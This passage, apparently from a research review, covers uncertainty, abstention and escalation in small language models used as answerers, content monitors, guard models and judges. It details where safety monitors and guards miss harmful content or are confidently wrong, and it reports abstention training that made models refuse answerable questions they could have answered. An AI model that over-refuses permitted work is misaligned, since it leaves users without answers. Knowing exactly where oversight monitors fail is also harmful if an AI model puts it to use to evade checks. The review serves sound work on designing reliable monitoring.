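Training raised Llama 3.1 8B from 0.60 to 0.84 and Qwen3 8B from 0.54 to 0.83 on a revised version of the faithfulness score used for hedging, averaged over ten datasets. The prompts from *MetaFaith* raised them only to 0.67 and 0.63. Accuracy did not fall. Liu and colleagues report that the findings extend to Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters.

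These scores are also above the 0.75 that a model would get by always stating 50%, if its consistency varied over the whole range, so the 8B models appear to have learned more than to use moderate numbers. But mistakes that a model makes consistently should still get high scores. Also, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rather than the small models, turned their confidence scores into hedges such as "probably".

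### Training a 3B model to recognise unanswerable questions

In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained Qwen2.5 3B to decline questions with missing information or false premises and to explain what was wrong with them. They first used supervised training on example answers, then reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, about 30% of which were unanswerable. On an unanswerable problem, "I don't know" earned 0.3 points, or 1 point if the model also identified what was missing. On an answerable problem, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer 0 and "I don't know" −1.

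The reward was therefore always lower for declining an answerable question than for answering it wrongly, even if the model could only guess. This reward trains a model to recognise flawed questions but discourages it from admitting gaps in its own knowledge.

The table shows results on the paper's own test, which draws on the same sources as the training data. The *d*′ values come from applying Park and colleagues' formula to the published rates. Declining to answer an unanswerable question counts as a hit, and declining to answer an answerable one counts as a false alarm.

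| Version of Qwen2.5 3B | Unanswerable declined | Answerable declined | *d*′ | Accuracy on answerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 9% | 19% | −0.43 | 49% |
| Untrained, five examples in the prompt | 59% | 23% | 0.96 | 50% |
| Trained, no penalty for declining answerable questions | 82% | 36% | 1.28 | 46% |
| Abstain-R1 | 68% | 20% | 1.30 | 57% |

Abstain-R1 declined more of the unanswerable questions than the far larger DeepSeek-R1, which declined 52%. However, five worked examples in the prompt produced most of the improvement without any training. Training raised *d*′ by about 0.3 more and improved accuracy. Removing the penalty made the model decline far more of both the answerable and unanswerable questions but barely changed *d*′, so the penalty mainly affected how readily the model declined.

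The gain was smaller on another set of questions that Liang and colleagues had not used in training. The model declined 40% of the unanswerable questions, up from 30%, and 17% of the answerable ones, up from 15%, which raised *d*′ from 0.50 to 0.71.

### More selective, or only more refusals?

An independent test shows that abstention training can have serious drawbacks. For *DECLINECRAFT*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) wrote 1,000 questions about the video game *Minecraft*. The answers to 300 of them depend on features added after the cut-off date of the documents that the models could search. Each model received five retrieved passages and could also use its own knowledge.

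Two of the models, Trust-Align 3B and 7B, are versions of Qwen2.5 that other researchers had trained to answer only from retrieved documents and abstain otherwise. The training raised correct abstention in the 3B model from 35.7% to 89.3%. But the trained model attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions, and its accuracy on them, counting refusals as zero, fell from 49.1% to 22.7%. The 7B model showed the same pattern.

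| Model | Unanswerable declined | Answerable declined | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust-Align 3B | 89% | 56% | 1.08 |
| Trust-Align 7B | 90% | 57% | 1.08 |
| Qwen2.5 3B with Abstain-R1's prompt | 76% | 24% | 1.40 |
| Abstain-R1 3B | 88% | 27% | 1.78 |
| Qwen3 4B | 51% | 3% | 1.94 |

Among answerable questions, Trust-Align refused the hard ones only slightly more often than the easy ones. The untrained 3B model scored 43% on the questions that Trust-Align 3B declined, and its overall accuracy implies a score of about 57% on the rest. Trust-Align 3B therefore declined many questions that the untrained model answered correctly. Thakur and colleagues note that Trust-Align's training did not allow for answers from the model's own knowledge. This can explain only some of the refusals, because the search returned the passage with the answer for 91% of the answerable questions.

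Abstain-R1 did better, but again its prompt accounts for much of the result. Giving the same prompt to the untrained Qwen2.5 3B raised correct abstention from 35.7% to 75.7%. Training then added another 12 points and raised *d*′ by almost 0.4, close to the gain over worked examples on Abstain-R1's own test. So at 3 billion parameters, training can make a model somewhat more selective than a good prompt does, but by much less than the rise in refusals suggests.

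Thakur and colleagues conclude that the three trained models face the same tradeoff between attempting and abstaining as other models, and do not improve on it. Qwen3 4B, a newer model without this training, was better than any of them at distinguishing answerable questions from unanswerable ones. It failed to abstain on about half of the unanswerable questions but declined hardly any of the answerable ones. Among the 20 open models in the main comparison, larger models answered more accurately but were not significantly better at abstaining when they should.

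## What follows for small models in deployment and monitoring?

A developer who deploys a small model has to decide which of its answers to trust. The usual method is deferral, which sends the model's answer to the user if its confidence reaches a chosen cut-off and otherwise sends the question to a person or a larger model. A program makes the comparison, so the model only has to produce a score that tends to be lower when it is wrong, rather than follow a numerical rule.

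The result is measured by coverage, the share of questions the model answers, and risk, the share of those answers that are wrong. A higher cut-off reduces coverage, but it reduces risk only if the model's confidence is selective, meaning it tends to be higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. Shen proves in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* that recalibrating the scores cannot make them more selective if it keeps them in the same order.

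### How many right answers justify a cut-off?

Suppose a model answers 20 test questions with confidence above the cut-off and gets them all right. Its risk could still be substantial, because a model that is wrong 10% of the time has a 12% chance of getting 20 in a row right. Shen uses the Clopper-Pearson bound, a standard way to put an upper limit on an error rate. If the model makes *k* errors in *n* answers above the cut-off, the test certifies that its risk is at most *r* when

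$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}\,r^{i}(1-r)^{n-i} \;\le\; \delta$$

The left side is the chance that a model with risk *r* would make at most *k* errors, and δ is the accepted chance of a false certificate, here 5%. With no errors, the condition becomes (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup> ≤ δ. For a risk of 10%, 0.9<sup>28</sup> is 0.052 and 0.9<sup>29</sup> is 0.047, so the developer needs 29 answers, all correct.

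Developers usually try several cut-offs and keep the best, which makes it more likely that the chosen one looks good by chance. Shen corrects for this by dividing δ by the number of cut-offs tried. The models in the study used about 20 different confidence values on average, and trying 20 cut-offs reduces δ from 5% to 0.25%.

| Risk budget | Answers needed with no errors, one cut-off | Answers needed with no errors, 20 cut-offs | Errors allowed in 200 answers, 20 cut-offs |
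|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 57 | 8 |
| 20% | 14 | 27 | 24 |

Shen used 200 questions per test to choose the cut-off. At a 20% risk budget, the procedure certified three of the 22 model-test pairs, and at 10% it certified none. Qwen2.5 14B was wrong on 8.1% of the science questions it answered in the final test, but at that rate it would make about 16 errors in 200 questions, twice the number allowed under the 10% budget. Certifying it at 10% would take roughly 2,000 questions.

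The model's confidence made little difference to two of the three certificates. On the science questions, Qwen2.5 14B answered 99.8% itself and Qwen2.5 7B answered 93.3%, so both qualified mainly because they were accurate. Confidence mattered more on TruthfulQA, where the 14B model answered 43.6% of the questions and got 14.2% of those wrong, compared with 21.5% if it had answered every question.

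### Cut-offs do not carry over to new questions

The certificate assumes that later questions resemble the ones used to choose the cut-off. To test what happens when they don't, Shen chose cut-offs for five models on the science questions, with a risk budget of 20%, and applied them to TruthfulQA. All five models exceeded the budget. Qwen2.5 14B came closest, with 21% of its answers wrong. Llama 3.1 8B answered 96% of the questions and got half of those wrong.

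Recalibrating the scores separately for each test fixed the problem for one model, Gemma 3 12B, which then answered 35% of the questions with an error rate of 21% instead of 33%. Recalibration did not help Llama, whose scores barely differ between right and wrong answers. A developer who moves a small model from one kind of question to another therefore needs new labelled examples, and may still find that no cut-off works.

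### Quantization can damage the signal without much loss of accuracy

Many small models run in quantized form, with each parameter stored in fewer bits (often 4 instead of 16) to save memory. In *Bigger or Cheaper?*, Ferdous (2026) measured how quantization affects confidence by testing three versions of Qwen2-VL on damaged and undamaged photographs of food, as in Ferdous's study of 2B models. The table gives averages over the 19 conditions.

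| | 2B, 16-bit | 2B, 4-bit | 7B, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90.4% | 88.8% | 93.5% |
| Replies with a readable confidence score | 99% | 64% | 100% |
| AUROC, stated confidence | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| AUROC, token probability | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.98 |

Quantization removed much of the 2B model's internal signal, and the model stopped giving a readable confidence score in a third of its replies. Its accuracy barely changed, so a developer who checked only accuracy would miss both problems.

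Ferdous also tested whether a cut-off based on token probability still worked on damaged photographs. The cut-off let each quantized model answer 90% of the undamaged ones. Under strong glare, the 2B model still answered 65% of the photographs and got 18% of those wrong. The 7B model answered only 44% and got none wrong. Ferdous therefore recommends using a fixed amount of memory for a larger quantized model instead of a smaller one at full precision.

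That advice rests on one model family and one type of photograph, and the experiment measured the effect of quantization only at 2 billion parameters. Even so, the result is a reason to test the exact version that will be deployed. Shen's eleven models, for example, were all quantized, so that study does not show how the full-precision versions would have done.

### A safety prompt in large models

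If the confidence score is poor, a developer can still prompt the model to abstain when uncertain. *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (Handler, Bedi and Shah, 2026) tested this on two sets of multiple-choice medical exam questions, with the correct option removed from half of the questions. On those questions, choosing any remaining option counted as a false action. All prompts allowed the models to abstain, and a second version added a safety instruction that encouraged them to do so when uncertain.

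| Model | False actions on US exam questions | With the safety prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 64% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% | 65% |
| Grok 3 | 75% | 29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% | 48% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78% | 53% |

On average, the prompt cut false actions from about 70% to 48%, both here and on a set of African exam questions. Grok 3 improved most but also lost accuracy on the questions that still had a right answer. The other four models lost an average of only one percentage point on those questions, so their extra abstentions were mostly on questions with no right answer.

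The prompt had less effect in open conversation. On 861 realistic health questions, the share of replies that gave guidance too early fell by 4 to 8 percentage points. On 191 questions that doctors had written to provoke unsafe advice, it fell by 9 to 20 points, but every model still gave such advice more than half the time.

None of these models is small, so the study cannot show whether a small model would respond to the same prompt. It does suggest that developers should expect limited benefit from the prompt, since even the models that responded selectively then chose a wrong option about half the time.

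### What a monitor's silence means

Organisations also use small models as monitors, because having a large model check every message would cost too much. The monitor's prompt may tell it to escalate a case to a larger model or a person when it is unsure. The value of this instruction depends on the same two properties as before, compliance and selectivity.

Suppose a monitor reads 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are harmful. It flags 12 of the harmful ones and 30 harmless ones. It classifies the other 958 as safe, though eight of them are harmful. The table shows three ways the monitor might respond to an instruction to escalate when unsure.

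| Response to the instruction | Escalated | Harmful outputs caught | Harmful among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never unsure | 0 | 0 | 8 of 958 (0.8%) |
| Unsure about a random 5% | 48 | 0.4 on average | 7.6 of 910 (0.8%) |
| Unsure mostly about its own misses | 48 | 6 | 2 of 910 (0.2%) |

A monitor whose stated confidence is saturated behaves as in the first row. When it expresses no uncertainty about an output, that is no better evidence of safety than its verdict of "safe" was without the instruction. In the second row, reviewers have more work and the remaining outputs are no safer.

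The evidence that small models behave in these ways comes mostly from question answering. Applying it to monitors is an inference, because a monitor judges someone else's text, usually chooses between two labels, and may see very few harmful cases. Research on monitors has measured how well their confidence identifies their errors, but settling the question would require giving small and large monitors the same prompt, with and without an instruction to escalate when unsure.

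### Small models as content moderators

The closest evidence is *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026), in which six general-purpose models decided whether to flag about 1,400 texts from seven existing benchmarks. Half of the texts were harmful. Each model also stated its confidence from 1 to 10, and Hu recorded the probability of its chosen label.

The table shows what happens if a person reviews the half of the texts on which a model's token probability is lowest. The last column, calculated from Hu's error rates, gives the share of the model's errors that fall in that half. A random half would contain 50% of them on average.

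| Model | Harmless texts flagged | Harmful texts missed | Errors, all texts | Errors, half not reviewed | Share of errors in reviewed half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15% | 26% | 20.5% | 8.4% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 19% | 9% | 13.6% | 4.4% | 84% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27% | 8% | 17.3% | 8.4% | 76% |
| Mistral 7B | 40% | 10% | 25.5% | 12.0% | 76% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 10% | 54% | 32.2% | 24.7% | 62% |
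| Llama 3.1 8B | 85% | 8% | 46.4% | 33.2% | 64% |

All six models have a useful signal. The larger Qwen model makes fewer errors than the smaller one, but its confidence is only slightly better for identifying its errors. The three 7-billion-parameter models differ far more from one another than the two Qwen models do.

In every model, stated confidence was better calibrated than token probability but worse at ranking errors. Hu measured ranking by averaging the error rate on unreviewed texts over all possible amounts of review. Using stated confidence instead of token probability to choose texts for review raised this average from 9.6% to 10.2% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 24.6% to 30.5% for OLMo. These increases are modest, so stated confidence still has some value in small moderators.

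Hu's method sends a fixed share of texts to review, so the scores only need to rank the texts usefully. An instruction to escalate below 70% confidence also depends on the scores' actual values. A model that scores everything 9 or 10 could still help under Hu's method, but it would never escalate under the 70% rule.

The prompt's format also affected the verdicts. When Hu swapped the letters for "flag" and "do not flag", the share of immoral actions OLMo missed in one benchmark fell from 80% to 2%, while the share of acceptable actions it flagged rose from 3% to 73%. A developer who saw only one of these versions would misjudge what kind of mistakes the model makes.

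### Guard models

Guard models are language models trained to label prompts or replies as safe or unsafe. Most report only a label, so researchers take the probability of the "safe" or "unsafe" token as their confidence. Hu tested four guards with 7 to 9 billion parameters. All four raised fewer false alarms than the general-purpose models did on average and were better calibrated. But Llama Guard 3 missed 35% of harmful texts and ShieldGemma missed 50%, partly because its policy covers only four types of harm. A text that a guard doesn't flag may therefore still contain a type of harm the guard was not trained to detect.

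Guards are often overconfident too. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang et al., 2024) examined nine of them on 12 datasets. Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard were 90 to 100% confident in most of their verdicts. Calibration also depended on which model had written the text. The original Llama Guard had an ECE of 0.11 on replies from Llama 2 and 0.49 on replies from Solar. A cut-off that works for one monitored model may therefore fail when the developer replaces that model.

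For deciding what to escalate, a guard's high-confidence errors matter most. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) finds that Qwen3Guard, one of the most accurate guards, is wrong with more than 90% confidence substantially more often than the paper's own guard. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports that smaller guards' scores varied more than those of larger ones when researchers paraphrased a text without changing its meaning.

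Training can improve even a very small guard. In *UniGuard*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) started with a 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard. They rewrote 1,000 cases in several formats, including single prompts, conversations and logs of agents using tools. The guard's target confidence on one version of a case was the average probability it gave to the correct label on the other versions. Training penalized confidence above the target more than confidence below it.

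On three tests with unfamiliar formats, ECE fell by an average of 35 percentage points. F1 rose by 45 points, so higher accuracy may explain much of the better calibration. The confidence comes from a classifier the researchers added to the model, not from the model's written output. A 0.6B monitor can therefore be well calibrated, but this result isn't evidence that an instruction would have the same effect.

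### Small judges

A judge is a model that grades other models' answers, for instance by choosing the better of two replies. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) compared ways of predicting when people would agree with a judge's choice, including stated confidence, token probability and a method called simulated annotators. This method runs the judge five times, each time with five examples of one person's preferences in the prompt, and averages the resulting probabilities.

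*VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) studies judges that check a text's claims against a source. Its method takes three measures from the judge's written reasoning: the share of steps that support the final verdict, how one-sided the checks of individual claims are, and whether the quotations appear in the source. A simple classifier, fitted on labelled verdicts, combines these measures into a confidence score. The table gives AUROCs for both studies.

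| Study | Judge and task | Stated confidence | Token probability | Study's own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jung and colleagues | Mistral 7B, chat replies | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Jung and colleagues | Mistral 7B, summaries | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Jung and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo, chat replies | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Jung and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo, summaries | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-4.1 Mini, attribution of claims | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
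| Qi and colleagues | GPT-4.1 Mini, overpromising | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.46 |

Stated confidence was about as poor in GPT-4 Turbo as in Mistral 7B, but token probability was clearly better in the larger model. In the last row, stated confidence beat both alternatives, so choosing a method in advance is risky.

Token probability can fail badly when a judge reasons before giving its verdict. In Qi and colleagues' tests of Qwen3.5 at 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters, token probability had an AUROC between 0.32 and 0.49, so these judges tended to be more confident when they were wrong. Escalating their least confident verdicts would have been worse than escalating at random. The method based on reasoning reached 0.56 to 0.70. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a guard that reasons first and gives 99.8% of its verdicts a probability of almost exactly zero or one. A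 guard in the same study that outputs only a label was well calibrated. Reasoning first probably has this effect because a model that has written an argument for a verdict is almost certain to give that verdict, whether or not the argument is sound.

### Passing doubtful cases to a stronger judge

Jung and colleagues also built a cascade in which Mistral 7B judges first, GPT-3.5 takes the cases Mistral is unsure about, and GPT-4 Turbo takes those GPT-3.5 is unsure about. They chose each cut-off with the same kind of bound that Shen uses. When the target was 90% agreement with people on summaries, the cascade judged 56% of the cases and abstained on the rest. It met the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data. Mistral made 28% of the judgements. A cascade that treated the models' confidence as accurate and used a cut-off of 90% never met the target.

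*JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tests a hosted judge, JEV, that returns label probabilities without any reasoning. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), with a cut-off of 90%, 34% of cases went on to GPT-6, and the combination kept 99% of GPT-6's accuracy at 57% of its fee.

Escalation cannot catch an error that the first judge makes confidently, and a second inexpensive judge may miss it too. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared JEV with three inexpensive language models. According to the summary in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, those models repeated nearly all of JEV's most confident errors, and a cascade that began with JEV barely beat the best single judge.

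How sure a monitor must be depends on what its mistakes cost. If a review costs *c*<sub>rev</sub>, an undetected error costs *c*<sub>mis</sub>, and the monitor is right with probability *s*, a review that always finds the error is worthwhile when

$$(1-s)\,c_{\text{mis}} > c_{\text{rev}}$$

*LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of a review in commercial content moderation at 64% of the cost of an error. At that ratio, a case should go to a person only if the model is more likely than not to be wrong. The paper's own cost formula adds the cost of missed errors and subtracts the same cost for caught ones, so it counts the benefit of review twice and favours more escalation.

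If an error costs 50 times as much as a review, every case with more than a 2% chance of error is worth reviewing. The monitor's score would then have to distinguish a 97% chance of being right from a 99% chance, and small models' stated confidence is least informative in that range. Bachar and colleagues train a simple classifier on several signals, including token probabilities, stated confidence, and two labels the model can use to report that the evidence or the policy is unclear. The classifier balanced cost and accuracy better than any single signal they tried.

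### Escalating on suspicion

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's system for blocking requests for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads the activations of the monitored model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, while it writes. If the probe's harmfulness score passes a low cut-off, the exchange goes to a second classifier based on the small commercial model Claude Haiku 4.5. The system uses the probe's score to make this decision rather than asking the first monitor whether it is unsure. The final score is a weighted average of the two scores.

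In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges to a second classifier, and the whole system would have refused 0.05%. Nearly all the escalations were false alarms, but they only used some computation, and users never noticed them. The system used about a fortieth as much computation as an earlier version that ran a language model on every exchange.

This design requires less of the first monitor, which only has to give harmful exchanges higher scores than most harmless ones and doesn't have to detect when its verdict is wrong. Developers can lower the cut-off until the monitor catches nearly all the harmful examples they have. They could do the same with a small guard model, using the probability it gives to "unsafe" as the score.

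The probe also made different mistakes from the language-model classifiers, whereas cheap judges can all be wrong in the same places. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two such classifiers' scores did with each other, and that combining the probe with a classifier worked better than combining two classifiers.

Probes also have limits. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B to recognise high-stakes conversations, in which a bad answer could do serious harm. The probes beat language-model monitors with 1 billion parameters and roughly matched several with 8 to 12 billion, using about a millionth of the compute. But at a cut-off that flagged 1% of ordinary conversations, the best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes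 ones, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor.

McKenzie and colleagues define uncertainty by rank and send the cases whose scores are closest to the median to a larger model, whatever the scores themselves are. They chose this rule because the probe's probabilities were not well calibrated. It would also suit a small model whose scores are bunched together but still in a useful order. The rule works best when serious and ordinary cases are about equally common, as in their tests. If only one case in a thousand is harmful, the median falls among clearly harmless cases.

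### Testing the model that will run

Results differ so much between models, tasks and prompts that developers cannot rely on published figures for a similar model. They can instead test the deployed model, in its quantized form and with its full system prompt, on labelled cases from its actual work, both with and without the uncertainty instruction.

To measure compliance, the developer compares the two runs and should also count the replies whose confidence score a program can read. To measure selectivity, the developer compares how often the model hedges, abstains or escalates when it is wrong and when it is right. If the model escalates 20 of 50 wrong answers and 15 of 150 right ones, the rates are 40% and 10%, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 16 to 44 points. With only 10 wrong answers, the same rates would be compatible with no difference, so the number of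 errors in the test matters more than the number of questions.

A monitor may receive too few harmful cases to produce enough errors for measurement, so the developer can add known harmful cases. The developer can use this enriched set to estimate the share of missed cases that the monitor escalates, but must use the rate of harmful cases in real traffic to calculate the risk that remains when the monitor doesn't escalate.

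The developer can use the same cases to test whether another trigger for escalation would work better than stated confidence. The developer holds the number of escalations fixed and counts how many errors each method catches, starting with random selection and a simple rule based on something like the length or topic of the text. If stated confidence catches no more errors than these, token probabilities or a probe may still work. If the instruction to express uncertainty has no effect, it is worth trying a few differently structured prompts and asking for confidence in a separate query before giving up on it.

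After choosing a method, the developer needs fresh cases to certify the cut-off, because it will look too good on the cases used to make the choice. A new quantization, a reworded prompt, a different monitored model or a new type of document can each invalidate the result, so any of these changes is a reason to repeat the test.
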